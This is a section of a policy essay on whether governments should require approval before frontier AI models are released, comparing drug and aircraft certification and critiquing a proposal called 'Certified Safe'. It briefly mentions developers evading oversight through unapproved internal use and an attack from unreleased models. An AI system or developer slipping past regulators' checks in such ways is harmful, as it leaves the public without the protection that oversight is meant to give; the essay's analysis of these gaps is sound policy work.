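
### Requiring approval before release

Governments could require developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, as drug makers must. Carmakers, by contrast, can sell a car until the regulator finds a violation. *Certified Safe*, which bases its proposal mainly on aircraft certification, argues that requiring approval makes companies produce evidence they would otherwise withhold or never collect. The maker of the poisonous antibiotic sold in 1937, for example, had checked only its flavour, appearance and fragrance.

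The proposal also notes that only a few expensive models would need approval, and that heads of AI companies have publicly supported the idea. In support, it cites just two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and its publication in 2024, despite more than ten million flights a year. This figure excludes the 737 MAX crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which involved an aircraft that American regulators had approved. Aviation is still extremely safe, but this is due to pilot training, maintenance and the reporting of near misses as well as certification.

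Drug approval depends on a kind of evidence that AI developers lack. In a drug trial, researchers give the medicine to some patients and not to others, then compare a stated result, such as survival. A frontier model has no single purpose, and nobody can run a trial of whether it helps terrorists. Timing would also be difficult, because the FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug about ten months after accepting the application, and OpenAI, at its recent pace, would release four models in that time. Frazier and Thierer's objection to early car rules also applies here, since people lose the benefits of a useful product while they wait.

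Approval also needs to cover what companies do before release. *Certified Safe* identifies unapproved internal use as one of the main ways a developer might evade the system, and the July attack came from models that OpenAI had not released. Supervising training, as the proposal recommends, would close much of the gap, but the regulator would need permanent access to a company's systems.

An agency that demanded proof of alignment now would have to either refuse every advanced model or accept inadequate evidence. Refusing them all would amount to a ban, which some people would support on safety grounds, but a legislature ought to debate a ban openly. Accepting inadequate evidence could falsely assure the public, just as the EPA's certificates falsely assured Volkswagen's customers. The agency could more honestly base a licence on duties an inspector can check, such as running a filter that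 blocks a stated share of attacks, and could require the developer to let inspectors rerun its safety tests after each major update.
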